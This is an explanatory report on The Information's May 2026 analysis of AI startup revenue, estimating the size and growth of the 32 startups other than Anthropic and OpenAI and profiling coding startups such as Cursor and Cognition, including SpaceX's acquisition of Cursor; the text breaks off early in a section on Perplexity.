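# AI startups other than Anthropic and OpenAI in The Information's May 2026 revenue analysis

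## What did The Information count, and who are the other 32 startups?

Generative AI startups are young private companies that sell AI models or products built on them. The models produce text, code, images or sound on request. On 17 May 2026, Amir Efrati and Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, a subscription technology business news site, estimated that 34 leading AI startups were together generating nearly $80 billion in annualized revenue, or $6.6 billion a month, up 112% in six months. About 89% of it went to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a share 4.5 percentage points higher than six months before, according to MT Newswires' *OpenAI, Anthropic's Share of AI Startup Revenues Grows to 89%* (2026). The other 32 startups shared the remaining 11%, a little under $9 billion a year.

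Annualized revenue, also called run rate, projects a recent month's revenue over a full year. *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, by Martin Peers, loosely describes it as the last month's revenue multiplied by 12. Early in 2025, Anthropic was making a little more than $115 million a month, which *Anthropic's Claude Drives Strong Revenue Growth While Powering 'Manus' Sensation*, by Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo, reported as annualized revenue of $1.4 billion. Anthropic had not yet earned that much over any twelve months. In mid-2025, Efrati reported in The Information that AI startups had passed $15 billion in annualized revenue, but warned that this was not the same as $15 billion in actual revenue. The companies had collected about $1.25 billion in May 2025.

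A fast-growing company's run rate is much higher than the revenue it collected over the past year. Wen Sang, co-founder of Genspark, which sells AI software for office work, said in *BlackRock Weighs $10B Investment in SpaceX IPO, Microsoft’s GitHub Alarm* (2026), an episode of The Information's daily video show, that Genspark had gone from nothing to a $250 million run rate within twelve months. If its monthly revenue had climbed in a straight line, Genspark would have collected about $125 million over that year. Startups also quote annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of subscriptions and other repeating contracts, but they define it in different ways and often use it loosely for annualized revenue.

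### What went into the total

Efrati and Palazzolo counted sales of AI applications and of access to the models that power them. A model maker trains general AI models and sells access to them, usually through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive an answer. The customer normally pays by the amount of text. An application startup sells a finished product and often pays another company for access to the model it uses. Genspark, for example, sells software that drafts presentations, spreadsheets and documents. Sang said it uses more than 70 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

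Few of the large companies make only models or only applications. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models and also sell their own applications, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Palazzolo said on the same show that Cursor, which makes a coding application, adapts open-source models for programming, partly to save on fees to the big model makers. She also acknowledged that application startups in the group are customers of the model makers in it, so the total counts some revenue twice.

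The figures come from The Information's Generative AI Database. Kalley Huang's *Generative AI Spurs Cloud Demand—and Competition* described it at launch as a list of 39 startups that make AI models or build services on them. Five months later it had passed 100 companies. By then, according to Akash Pasricha's *Behind the Explosion of Generative AI Startups*, reporters were recording each company's backers, revenue, cloud providers and the model it used. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* says the database covered more than 700 software and services companies by May 2026, so the 34 startups are a small selection. The Information calls them "leading" startups, but its public summary gives no revenue threshold for inclusion.

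The count excludes two groups, one of which is infrastructure startups that rent out servers with Nvidia's AI chips. That rule also seems to exclude Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI. The Information says these three rent Nvidia servers to application developers and help them customize open-source models, so they resemble the counted startups but don't clearly belong with them.

The analysis also excludes public companies, some of which sell a great deal of AI. MediaPost, drawing on the article, reports that Microsoft has made at least $6 billion in actual revenue from its Copilot applications. Google sells its Gemini models and builds them into office software. About a dozen large business software firms, including Salesforce and ServiceNow, are together on track to make billions of dollars a year from AI features. Adding such companies to the table would require separating their AI revenue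 from the rest. For example, Google's AI answers appear to have increased its search advertising revenue, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of that income counts as AI revenue.

*The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined* (Buchanan, 2026) notes that Anthropic went public in November 2026. Repeating the May count under the same rule, which covered only private companies, would now exclude the company with the most revenue.

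### The names on record

The Information keeps its full list for subscribers, and the outlets that summarized the May article named only a few of the companies. MediaPost listed Cursor, Cognition and ElevenLabs alongside the two leaders "and 29 others", and mentioned Perplexity later in the article. Chi-gyu Hwang, of the South Korean technology site DigitalToday, placed Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition among "the remaining 32". Those three had crossed $500 million in annualized revenue since December, joining Cursor. So four of the 32 have firm public confirmation for May.

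An earlier analysis in the same series gives more names. On 14 January 2026, Palazzolo reported in The Information that annualized revenue at "AI native" companies, those that sell AI models or applications, had risen in seven months from $15 billion to more than $30 billion. That analysis covered 32 companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas May's covered 32 besides those two. The Information must therefore have added at least two companies between the analyses, and more if it dropped any.

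DigitalToday listed the ten largest companies in the January group: Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor, Cognition, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Lovable, Suno, xAI and Perplexity. It also used The Information's revenue estimate to discuss OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot company outside the top ten. OpenEvidence was therefore probably in the January group, though DigitalToday did not say so outright.

| Company | Main product | Coverage of the January edition | Coverage of the May edition |
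|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Coding application | Top ten | Counted, above $500 million |
| Cognition | Devin, a coding agent | Top ten | Counted, above $500 million |
| ElevenLabs | Synthetic voices | Top ten | Counted, above $500 million |
| Perplexity | AI search | Top ten | Counted, above $500 million |
| Midjourney | Image generation | Top ten | No mention |
| Lovable | Building apps from written descriptions | Top ten | No mention |
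| Suno | Music generation | Top ten | No mention |
| xAI | The Grok models and chatbot | Top ten | No mention |
| OpenEvidence | Chatbot for doctors | Discussed, outside the top ten | No mention |

A company's absence from the May summaries is weak evidence that it was dropped from the list, because the summaries were short and highlighted companies that had just passed a round number. Midjourney, Lovable and Suno were large enough for the top ten around the turn of the year, and it would be odd if Efrati and Palazzolo had removed them from a list that grew. The inference is that all three very probably remain among the 32.

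More than twenty of the companies have not been publicly named, but the January figures give a rough idea of their size. DigitalToday reported that the top ten held 94% of the revenue, so the other 22 shared about 6% of a total somewhat above $30 billion. That is roughly $2 billion, or an average of around $90 million each. DigitalToday also reported that 13 application developers had passed $100 million in annualized revenue in the preceding six months. The typical unnamed company was therefore about that size, far smaller than Cursor, which had already passed $1 billion.

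Many other startups fit this profile, but no report places them in the count. Genspark had a $250 million run rate at the end of March. Gamma, which builds presentations with AI, passed $100 million in annualized revenue with 50 employees, according to MarketScale. Either company may be in the count, but their figures can't be used as a substitute for the group's.

### xAI after the SpaceX deal

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, is the hardest case. On 3 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Altss, a provider of data on investors, has since described xAI as no longer a standalone company. Forbes took a similar view in its own ranking of AI startups, the AI 50. MarketScale reports that the magazine counted xAI among three companies from its 2025 list that larger players had absorbed.

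It is unknown whether Efrati and Palazzolo did the same. They excluded public companies, but that would not have ruled out xAI, because its owner, SpaceX, was still private. On 18 May, the day after the article came out, Corey Weinberg of The Information was still discussing SpaceX's coming share sale. SpaceX's main business was rockets and satellites, so the reporters could reasonably have listed xAI's revenue separately or left it out.

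xAI is not on the list of startups above $500 million, but that is only weak evidence that it was left out of the May count. Altss puts xAI's reported revenue at about $250 million over six months before the merger, or roughly $500 million a year, so xAI could have been counted and still fallen short of the mark. xAI was counted in January but is unconfirmed for May. Including it would have a modest effect on the total, since $500 million would be about 6% of what the other 32 earned together.

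### Conflicting figures for Anthropic and OpenAI

The original analysis is behind a paywall, so most readers learned of it through summaries, which disagree about the position of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Hwang and The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* both place Sequoia among investors who expect model makers to capture most of the value in AI. MediaPost suggests the opposite, quoting "Tools people actually use will win" from the firm's principles.

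The Information's article, as quoted by MediaPost, credits Anthropic with "about half that amount", meaning half of the $80 billion, and says Anthropic had recently overtaken OpenAI. That puts Anthropic near $40 billion and, since the two companies together account for 89% of the total, leaves OpenAI about $31 billion.

Other reporting supports this split. Sri Muppidi of The Information reported that in early April Anthropic put its annualized revenue above $30 billion, up from $19 billion about a month earlier. A further rise to about $40 billion by mid-May fits that pace.

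OpenAI's figure of about $31 billion also fits other reports. Muppidi's *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap* puts the company's annualized revenue at $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and a little over $25 billion in February 2026. It would have had to grow by roughly another 25% to reach $31 billion in May. OpenAI later told investors that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after a jump of nearly 50%, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That is a pace of $40 billion a year, which makes about $31 billion in May plausible.

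Nine days after the analysis, Efrati and Sri Muppidi reported in The Information that Anthropic was probably generating at least 35% more revenue than OpenAI. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, relayed the amounts as nearly $45 billion for Anthropic and about $33 billion for OpenAI. Together that is $78 billion, about $7 billion more than the two companies' 89% share of the May total. The most likely reason is timing, since Anthropic's run rate rose by about $15 billion between early April and late May, and data only a few weeks older would produce a gap of that size. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) shows revenue continuing to rise into the summer, with Anthropic reportedly at $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI at just over $40 billion in August.

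On 10 April, Albergotti (2026) disputed that Anthropic had moved ahead, writing in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* that OpenAI still led. The comparison is difficult partly because the two companies account differently for some sales made through cloud partners, which Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes. Correcting for this could change the order of two companies with similar revenue.

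## How large was the 11%, and how fast did it grow?

The published summaries of the May analysis give the total, the two leaders' share, and the change in each over six months. They don't give a dollar figure or growth rate for the other 32 startups, so those below are estimates calculated from the published numbers. All dollar amounts are annualized revenue unless noted.

Eleven percent of $80 billion is $8.8 billion a year, or about $730 million a month. The annual figure is close to the run rate of Anthropic alone at the end of 2025, which was about $9 billion, according to Bloomberg figures in Channel Insider's *Anthropic Widens Lead Over OpenAI as Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (2026).

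The group's revenue rose 112% in six months to $80 billion, so it started at about $37.7 billion. The two leaders' share rose 4.5 percentage points over that period, from 84.5% to 89%. The other 32 therefore started with 15.5% of the total, or about $5.8 billion, and grew about 50% to $8.8 billion, while the two leaders grew about 123%, from $31.9 billion to $71.2 billion. The 32 accounted for only about $3 billion, or 7%, of the roughly $42 billion that the whole group added.

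Rounding hardly changes the 50% growth figure. The growth multiple is 2.12 × 11 ÷ 15.5, which doesn't depend on the dollar total, so it doesn't matter that the total was "nearly" $80 billion. The leaders' share could have been anywhere from 88.5% to 89.5%, and the 32 startups would have grown by 52% at the low end and 48% at the high end. Their revenue is less certain. Half a point of $80 billion is $400 million, so it could be anywhere from $8.4 billion to $9.2 billion.

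The 32 startups probably grew by 50% in four or five months, rather than six. You and Bye put the two leaders' combined revenue at about $30 billion at the start of 2026. Both companies were growing quickly, so their revenue in mid-November should have been lower than that, but the derived figure is $31.9 billion. The Information's earlier data therefore probably dates from around the new year. Its May data was probably a few weeks old, which is consistent with Bloomberg's higher figure of $47 billion for Anthropic that month.

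The leaders' 123% growth also combines two very different rates. OpenAI grew about 45%, from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to about $31 billion in the May analysis, while Anthropic more than quadrupled. The other 32 startups roughly kept pace with OpenAI, so their share of the total fell because of Anthropic's growth.

### A few large companies and many small ones

The $8.8 billion is divided very unevenly among the 32 startups, which average about $275 million each. Cursor is by far the largest. Its annualized revenue had reportedly reached $2.7 billion by mid-2026, about 14 times the level of a year earlier, according to 鲍's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a profile on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The profile also implies about $2 billion for February, which makes the later figure believable.

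Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition had each just passed $500 million. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Cognition at $492 million in April, and Hwang puts ElevenLabs at a little over $500 million in early May. $500 million is therefore a fair estimate for each of the three.

| Companies | Combined revenue | Average per company | Share of the $8.8 billion |
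|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion | 31% |
| Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition | $1.5 billion | $500 million | 17% |
| Remaining 28 | $4.6 billion | $165 million | 52% |

Four companies held nearly half of the revenue outside the two leaders. The average for the remaining 28 would rise only slightly, from $165 million to $175 million, if Cursor was at just $2.4 billion when The Information took its figures.

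Most of the 28 were probably below that average, because a few larger companies raise it. Suno was already above $200 million in the January edition, when the companies outside the top ten averaged around $90 million. The 13 application developers had just passed $100 million, which suggests that many startups were near that level, though DigitalToday didn't say whether all 13 were in the count. At $100 million each, the 13 would total $1.3 billion, about half of what Cursor was making by May.

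Growth was also uneven. Cursor had passed $1 billion by the January edition, so it probably accounted for more than half of the $3 billion that the 32 startups added. The other 31 grew by between a quarter and a third.

Removing the next three companies lowers the figure a little more. Around the turn of the year, Cognition was at about $400 million and ElevenLabs at about $350 million. Perplexity was probably at $300 million or less, since a 50% jump in one month took it past $450 million in March. After subtracting all four companies, the remaining 28 grew from about $3.7 billion to $4.6 billion over the period, or about 25%. This estimate is the least reliable because it includes the errors in all the others. Still, it suggests that the typical company among the 32 grew at about half the group's rate.

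### From June 2025 to May 2026

The Information has published similar totals since mid-2025. In the June 2025 edition, it put the total at just over $15 billion, with OpenAI at $10 billion and Anthropic at $3 billion. Those two companies had about 87% of the total, and everyone else had about $2 billion.

| Period | Total | Two leaders | Everyone else | Leaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 edition | $15 billion | $13 billion | $2 billion | 87% |
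| About six months before May 2026 | $37.7 billion | $31.9 billion | $5.8 billion | 84.5% |
| May 2026 edition | $80 billion | $71.2 billion | $8.8 billion | 89% |

Anthropic and OpenAI's share of revenue fell in the second half of 2025 and then rose. In that half-year, the smaller companies' revenue nearly tripled, while the two leaders' revenue grew to about two and a half times its earlier level. In the following months, the smaller companies' growth slowed to 50%, while the leaders' revenue more than doubled again.

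The fall of about two points is weak evidence of a real shift, because The Information said only that the total had "passed" $15 billion. If the total was $15.4 billion, the leaders had 84% in June 2025 and their share didn't fall. But the companies collected $1.25 billion in May 2025, which is almost exactly $15 billion a year, so 87% remains the best estimate.

The share also depends on which week the figures come from. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* that Anthropic had passed $4 billion in annualized revenue, up from $3 billion a month before. That one-month gain was half the combined annualized revenue of all the smaller companies. Using $4 billion in the June 2025 calculation, with nothing else changed, raises the leaders' share from 86.7% to 87.5%.

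The later rise from 84.5% to 89% is better supported. MediaPost and MT Newswires both describe it as a change within "the same group", which means that The Information compared the same 34 companies at both dates. The January edition roughly confirms the 84.5%. DigitalToday's report on that edition says that the two leaders had nearly 85% "of the top 10" companies' revenue, and that the top ten had 94% of the whole. It probably meant nearly 85% of the whole, because that matches the 84.5% derived from the May edition, whereas the literal wording would give the leaders only about 80%.

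The January edition's total of "more than $30 billion" is harder to reconcile with the May edition, which implies $37.7 billion for about the same time. The gap may be several billion dollars, and adding two companies of typical size would account for only a few hundred million of that. More likely, The Information updated its figures. OpenAI and Anthropic together were making about $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, and if that was 84.5% of the total, the total was about $36 billion.

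The growth rate depends heavily on the starting figure. If the smaller companies had started at 15.5% of $30 billion, which is less than $4.7 billion, they would have grown by almost 90%. The 50% figure is the better estimate because it comes from a comparison of one set of companies within a single edition.

### Why the changing list matters

Comparisons across editions are less reliable because the list of companies changes. It grew by at least two companies between January and May, and no public summary gives how many it had in June 2025. Some of the apparent near-tripling in late 2025 may therefore come from additions to the list. For example, ten added companies with $100 million each would account for $1 billion of the $3.8 billion increase.

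Removing one large company from the list would have a bigger effect. In June 2026, days after its shares began trading, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock (Fortune, 2026). Cursor could then drop off the list, which excludes public companies. Taking Cursor's $2.7 billion out of the May figures would raise the leaders' share from 89% to 92% without any change in customer spending.

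The May edition avoided this problem in its six-month comparison by keeping the list fixed, but The Information chose companies that were leading in May 2026. The list was therefore likely to include startups that had recently started growing fast, and unlikely to include any that had shrunk or closed since the autumn. AI startups as a whole probably grew more slowly than the 50% reported for this group.

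### Compared with other software companies

If the 32 startups kept growing 50% every six months, their revenue would rise about 125% in a year. SaaS Capital's *2026 Private B2B SaaS Company Growth Rate Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 private companies that sell subscription software to businesses and found median growth of 22% a year, down from 25% in 2024. That is about 10% every six months, a fifth of the startups' rate.

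Public software companies are growing more slowly still. In *As the world follows every whisper & rumor from AI*, the venture investor Tunguz (2025) compiled a dataset in which the median company was growing 13.7% a year. For 2026, PitchBook expected a median barely in double digits, according to its *Q4 2025 Enterprise SaaS Public Comp Sheet and Valuation Guide*. At the start of May, Meritech (2026), an investment firm that tracks listed software companies, counted only a few growing by more than 30% a year. Even the 28 smaller startups grew about 25% in half a year, a pace of more than 50% a year.

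These comparisons make the startups' growth look somewhat more impressive than it should. The benchmarks are medians, so half of the companies in them grew faster, while the 50% is growth in the startups' pooled revenue, which Cursor heavily affects. It's also easier to grow quickly from a small base, though this applies less to Cursor, the only one of the 32 publicly reported to be above $1 billion. You and Bye note that it is extremely rare for a technology company of that size to grow by more than 100% a year, and Cursor grew much faster than that.

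Public companies usually report growth by comparing a quarter's actual revenue with the same quarter a year earlier, which smooths out unusual months. Growth in annualized revenue is based on two short snapshots, so one strong month, such as Perplexity's March, counts in full even if customers don't keep spending at that rate.

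## What do Cursor, Cognition and other coding startups sell?

Coding tools are the largest known business among the other 32 startups. Cursor and Cognition alone had at least $3.2 billion of the group's $8.8 billion in annualized revenue in May 2026, or 36%. Both sell to people who make software. Cursor is an editor in which a programmer writes code with the help of AI models, while Cognition's Devin is an agent, a program that carries out a whole task with little supervision. Lovable, very probably also among the 32, sells a tool that builds an app from a written description, so its customers don't need to know how to program.

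Cursor's position has changed the most since May. SpaceX bought Anysphere, which makes Cursor, in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November.

### Cursor: an editor with AI built in

Cursor is an integrated development environment, a program for writing, running and correcting code, with AI models built in. In its first years it mostly completed the next few lines as the programmer typed. It can now take on larger jobs, such as rewriting an old program in a new language. In *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B*, Deutscher (2026) explains that Cursor splits a complex request into smaller steps and gives each one to a separate agent. The agents run in isolated cloud environments called sandboxes. Developers can upload instructions on how to do particular jobs.

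Cursor sells to individual programmers and company engineering teams. Deutscher cites a May 2026 CNBC report that more than 1 million people used Cursor every day.

Cursor's customers pay a subscription, and heavy users pay more. The standard individual plan cost $20 a month in 2025, and until June it included 500 requests to the faster models. An agent working through a long task processes far more text than a model answering a short question, which raises the fees Cursor pays for models. In June 2025 the company replaced the 500 requests with $20 worth of model use at API prices and added a $200 plan. Some customers used up the new allowance quickly and got unexpected bills. Cursor apologized in July and offered refunds but kept the new system.

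Usage-based pricing lets Cursor's revenue grow even when its number of customers doesn't. The revenue estimate used so far for May, $2.7 billion, works out to $2,700 a year, or $225 a month, for each of its 1 million daily users. The true average per paying customer is lower, since some don't open the program every day. Even so, much of the revenue probably comes from business contracts and heavy use, and less from the $20 plan.

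### How much does Cursor earn?

Cursor's annualized revenue was about $2 billion in February 2026, but published mid-year figures differ. The Wallstreetcn profile gives $2.7 billion. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a June Reuters report of $2.6 billion from sales to businesses alone. Sacra estimates about $4 billion.

These numbers are consistent if individual subscribers were paying Cursor about $1.4 billion a year on top of what businesses paid. In that case, the $2.7 billion probably also excludes what individuals paid.

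SpaceX's accounts support the higher estimate. According to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that Cursor had brought in $608 million between 14 August, when the purchase was completed, and the end of September. That is 48 days, so the annual pace was about $4.6 billion. The $608 million is the most reliable of these figures because a listed company reported it for a defined period. If Cursor's total had been only $2.7 billion in May, it would have had to grow 70% in less than four months, much faster than it grew in the spring.

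The Information's figure for Cursor isn't public, so $2.7 billion is best treated as a minimum. If Cursor's revenue had already reached $4 billion in May and The Information counted all of it, Cursor would account for about 45% of the 32 startups' revenue instead of 31%, and the 28 smaller companies would average about $120 million each instead of $165 million.

### Cognition: an agent for whole tasks

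A Devin customer describes a task, such as fixing a bug or moving an old program to a newer version of its language. Devin works on its own computer in the cloud, where it edits the code, runs tests and submits the result for a person to review. The customer can assign several tasks at once and come back later. This suits companies with a lot of old code and many repetitive repairs. Cognition's customers include large firms such as Goldman Sachs.

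Cognition has also moved from a flat fee toward charging for work done. It first sold Devin to teams for $500 a month. In April 2025 it cut the entry price to $20 and charged $2.25 for each unit of computing, which it described as roughly 15 minutes of Devin's work.

Hwang reports that Cognition's annual recurring revenue rose from about $73 million in June 2025 to more than $500 million in May 2026. Part of that nearly sevenfold increase came from acquiring Windsurf, the maker of an editor much like Cursor, in July 2025. Google had just hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology for $2.4 billion, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. Cognition put Windsurf's annual recurring revenue at $82 million, slightly more than Devin's.

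The purchase therefore accounts directly for about a fifth of the $430 million increase. Cognition grew a little more than threefold from the two companies' combined $155 million. The published totals don't separate Devin from Windsurf after the purchase, so it isn't clear which product produced the later growth. Cognition could also sell Devin to Windsurf's existing customers, so some of Devin's growth may have come from the deal too.

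Most of the growth came in 2025. Cognition's annualized revenue was about $400 million in The Information's January edition and grew roughly 25% by May. Investors still expected much more growth, since Hwang reports that Cognition was seeking funding at a $25 billion valuation, about 50 times its annualized revenue. SpaceX agreed to pay 15 to 23 times annualized revenue for Cursor, depending on which revenue estimate is right.

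### Lovable and Replit: apps from a description

Lovable, a Swedish company, sells to people who may never have written code. A customer might use ordinary language to describe a booking page for a hair salon. The software produces a working version, which the customer changes by typing further requests. Typical buyers are founders testing an idea, designers, and office workers who would otherwise wait for their company's engineers. In 2025 the standard paid plan cost $25 a month and included a set number of credits, some of which were used by each request. Customers who needed more moved to a larger plan.

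Lovable reported $100 million in annual recurring revenue in July 2025, eight months after launch, and $200 million that November. The January edition supports the second figure, since it placed Lovable in the top ten alongside Suno, which had also passed $200 million. Hwang didn't name Lovable among the companies that had crossed $500 million by May 2026, so its annual recurring revenue was probably between $200 million and $500 million then.

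Replit sells a similar product to a slightly more technical audience. It began as a website for writing and running code, and its customers can still edit the code themselves. Its main individual plan cost $25 a month in 2025, and it charged extra for agent work depending on how long and complicated the job was. In September 2025, Replit said its annualized revenue was $150 million, up from $2.8 million less than a year before.

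No public summary of either edition lists Replit among the startups counted. Replit would have been too small for January's top ten if Suno was near the bottom of that list. But its $150 million is well above the average of about $90 million for the companies outside the top ten, so it could easily be one of the unnamed startups.

| Company | Main buyers | How it charges | Latest public revenue pace | In the May count? |
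|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Programmers and engineering teams | Subscription plus usage | About $4.6 billion, August–September 2026 | Yes |
| Cognition | Engineering departments, often at large companies | Mainly by work done for Devin | Above $500 million, May 2026 | Yes |
| Lovable | People with little or no programming experience | Subscription with credits | $200 million, November 2025 | Very probably |
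| Replit | Beginners and programmers | Subscription plus usage | $150 million, September 2025 | Unknown |

The figures for Lovable and Replit are about a year old, and both companies were growing quickly, so the figures can't be compared directly with Cursor's.

### The contest with Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. It started as a tool for the terminal, a window in which programmers type commands. A programmer describes a change, and Claude reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests. OpenAI's Codex does much the same work, on the programmer's computer or in the cloud. Claude Code comes with a paid Claude subscription and Codex with a ChatGPT subscription, so many people have one of them before they consider buying Cursor.

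Claude Code and Cursor were about the same size at the turn of the year. DigitalToday puts each above $1 billion in annualized revenue and reports that Google engineers and some people who aren't professional developers had begun using Claude Code. By February 2026 Claude Code was ahead, at more than $2.5 billion according to Anthropic, compared with about $2 billion for Cursor. There is no good comparable figure for Codex because its revenue is mixed in with ChatGPT subscriptions.

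Cursor's managers treated Claude Code as an emergency. On 5 January 2026, chief executive Michael Truell called an all-staff meeting and announced that Cursor needed to build its own AI model, according to The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings*. The company would cancel unnecessary meetings, and he warned employees they might have to help. The Executive Brief is obscure and relies on unnamed employees, but Sacra also reports that Truell declared a state of emergency to put model training first.

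Cursor had already released a coding model called Composer in October 2025, so the aim was presumably a much stronger one. A model of its own would make Cursor less dependent on Anthropic, which was both a major supplier and its most dangerous competitor. It would also let Cursor set the price of using the model.

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. Deutscher reports that Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic (artificially created) tasks as the previous version. Cursor also used the Muon training method, and said its version of Muon could do some jobs with eight graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) that would usually take 16. SpaceX reportedly gave Cursor access to tens of thousands of GPUs for the work.

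Cursor continued to offer other companies' models alongside Composer. Ehsan (2026) points out in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which model they used. When a new model from Google or OpenAI did better at some task, a Cursor customer could switch to it without changing editors. Claude Code's users, by contrast, work mainly with Anthropic's models.

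Cursor's revenue more than doubled between February and September 2026 despite Claude Code's success, as demand for coding tools was rising fast enough for both to grow. Without a recent revenue figure for Claude Code, it's hard to tell whether the gap between them has widened.

### Why SpaceX bought Cursor

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor began in April 2026 as a partnership to train models. SpaceX would supply the GPUs, and Cursor would contribute staff, data, prompts and software code. SpaceX said it would either pay $10 billion for the collaboration or buy Cursor outright by the end of the year. Before that, according to Deutscher, Cursor had reportedly been seeking funding at a valuation of more than $50 billion, with Nvidia expected to take part. The eventual price of $60 billion was at most 20% above that valuation.

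SpaceX announced the purchase on 16 June, days after its stock market debut raised $75 billion, as CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion* reports. Under the binding agreement, Cursor's owners would receive SpaceX shares instead of cash. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reports that a SpaceX subsidiary called X67 Inc. would merge into Anysphere, which would survive as a company wholly owned by SpaceX. The agreement fixed the value at $60 billion, but the number of shares would depend on SpaceX's average share price over the seven trading days before completion.

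The deal closed on 14 August. Nordqvist, citing SpaceX's filing, reports that Anysphere's shareholders received rights to about 389 million SpaceX shares. Staff with vested stock awards (those they already had full rights to) received almost 2 million more. Together, these shares made up about 3% of SpaceX. The $60 billion also includes unvested awards and stock options, which SpaceX replaced with its own awards.

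SpaceX wanted Cursor partly to improve its own models. Its Grok models had lagged behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Dina describes Grok as especially weak at writing code. SpaceX said in its prospectus, the document for investors in its share sale, that coding produces structured information and quick feedback useful for training. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so each attempt gives a model a fairly clear signal. SpaceX also expected Cursor to supply data from developers' daily work and to bring Grok to more business customers.

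The main attraction for Cursor was computing power. In April it had said that a shortage was holding back its models. On the day the deal closed, Cursor said it would now have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" and could offer customers more capable models at lower cost. This explanation is believable because Anysphere had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of January and wasn't about to run out of money. Sacra adds that Cursor was spending more to deliver its product than it charged and needed an owner that could finance its growth.

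The two companies were already releasing models together. Grok 4.5 came out in July, and Cursor offered it on every plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, two days before the deal closed.

### OpenAI's withdrawal and return

Two weeks after SpaceX completed the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would withhold future models, including Astra, its next flagship. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust of Elon Musk's companies as the reason. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, or training a model on the output of another company's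 model. OpenAI used a right in its contract with Cursor to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership.

After the notice, customers kept access to existing models during the transition. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models after the deadline by paying OpenAI directly and connecting their own accounts to Cursor. This would be less convenient than a single bill for a company with hundreds of programmers, and Cursor would lose the sale.

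Anthropic did the opposite, although its Claude Code competes with Cursor. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to add computing power for Claude models in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext. Anthropic had a reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX because it was also a customer of SpaceX's data centers.

The research firm IDC (2026) expected the withdrawal to help Codex by removing a leading alternative for coding with OpenAI's models. It also expected SpaceX to tie Cursor more closely to Grok, and Claude to keep an important sales channel.

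The break never took effect, because OpenAI extended the November deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the product now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI hasn't published the details, but limits on outputs would address its complaint about distillation.

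SpaceX had renamed Cursor as Grok Build two days earlier. The brand now covers both Cursor's editor and SpaceX's own terminal tool. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) notes that both run on Cursor's harness, the software that gives a model files, tools and instructions. The terminal tool also works with models from Anthropic and Google and with several open-weight models, which anyone can download. 凤凰网 reports that users can import their Claude Code settings and continue conversations from Claude Code or Codex. SpaceX is therefore trying to win customers from both rivals while still selling access to their models.

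Cursor has so far kept its choice of models under SpaceX's ownership. But the dispute showed that this choice depends on suppliers who can withdraw their models, and the risk is greater now that Cursor's owner makes a model that competes with theirs.

Cursor is also a large addition to SpaceX's AI business. That division, which includes Grok, the social network X and rented computing power, had $2.56 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. At its late-summer pace, Cursor would bring in about $1.15 billion a quarter, 45% of that amount. Cognition is now the largest coding startup still independent among the companies confirmed in the May count, and in May it had less than a fifth of Cursor's revenue.

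## How does Perplexity make money, and why did its revenue jump in 2026?

Unlike Cursor and Cognition, Perplexity sells mostly to people who don't write software. It began in 2022 as a search engine that answers questions in full sentences and cites its sources. In February 2026 it added an agent that carries out office work. Perplexity sells subscriptions and charges extra for heavy use of the agent. Its annualized revenue rose from about $232 million to $1 billion in 2026. At the time of the May analysis it had just passed $500 million, or about 6% of the total for the other 32 startups.

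### From a question to an answer with sources

A language model alone is a poor source of news. It learns from text that existed before a certain date. Contrary Research, which profiles startups, points out that training on newer text is expensive and that models sometimes make up facts. To address these problems, Perplexity searches the web each time someone asks a question.

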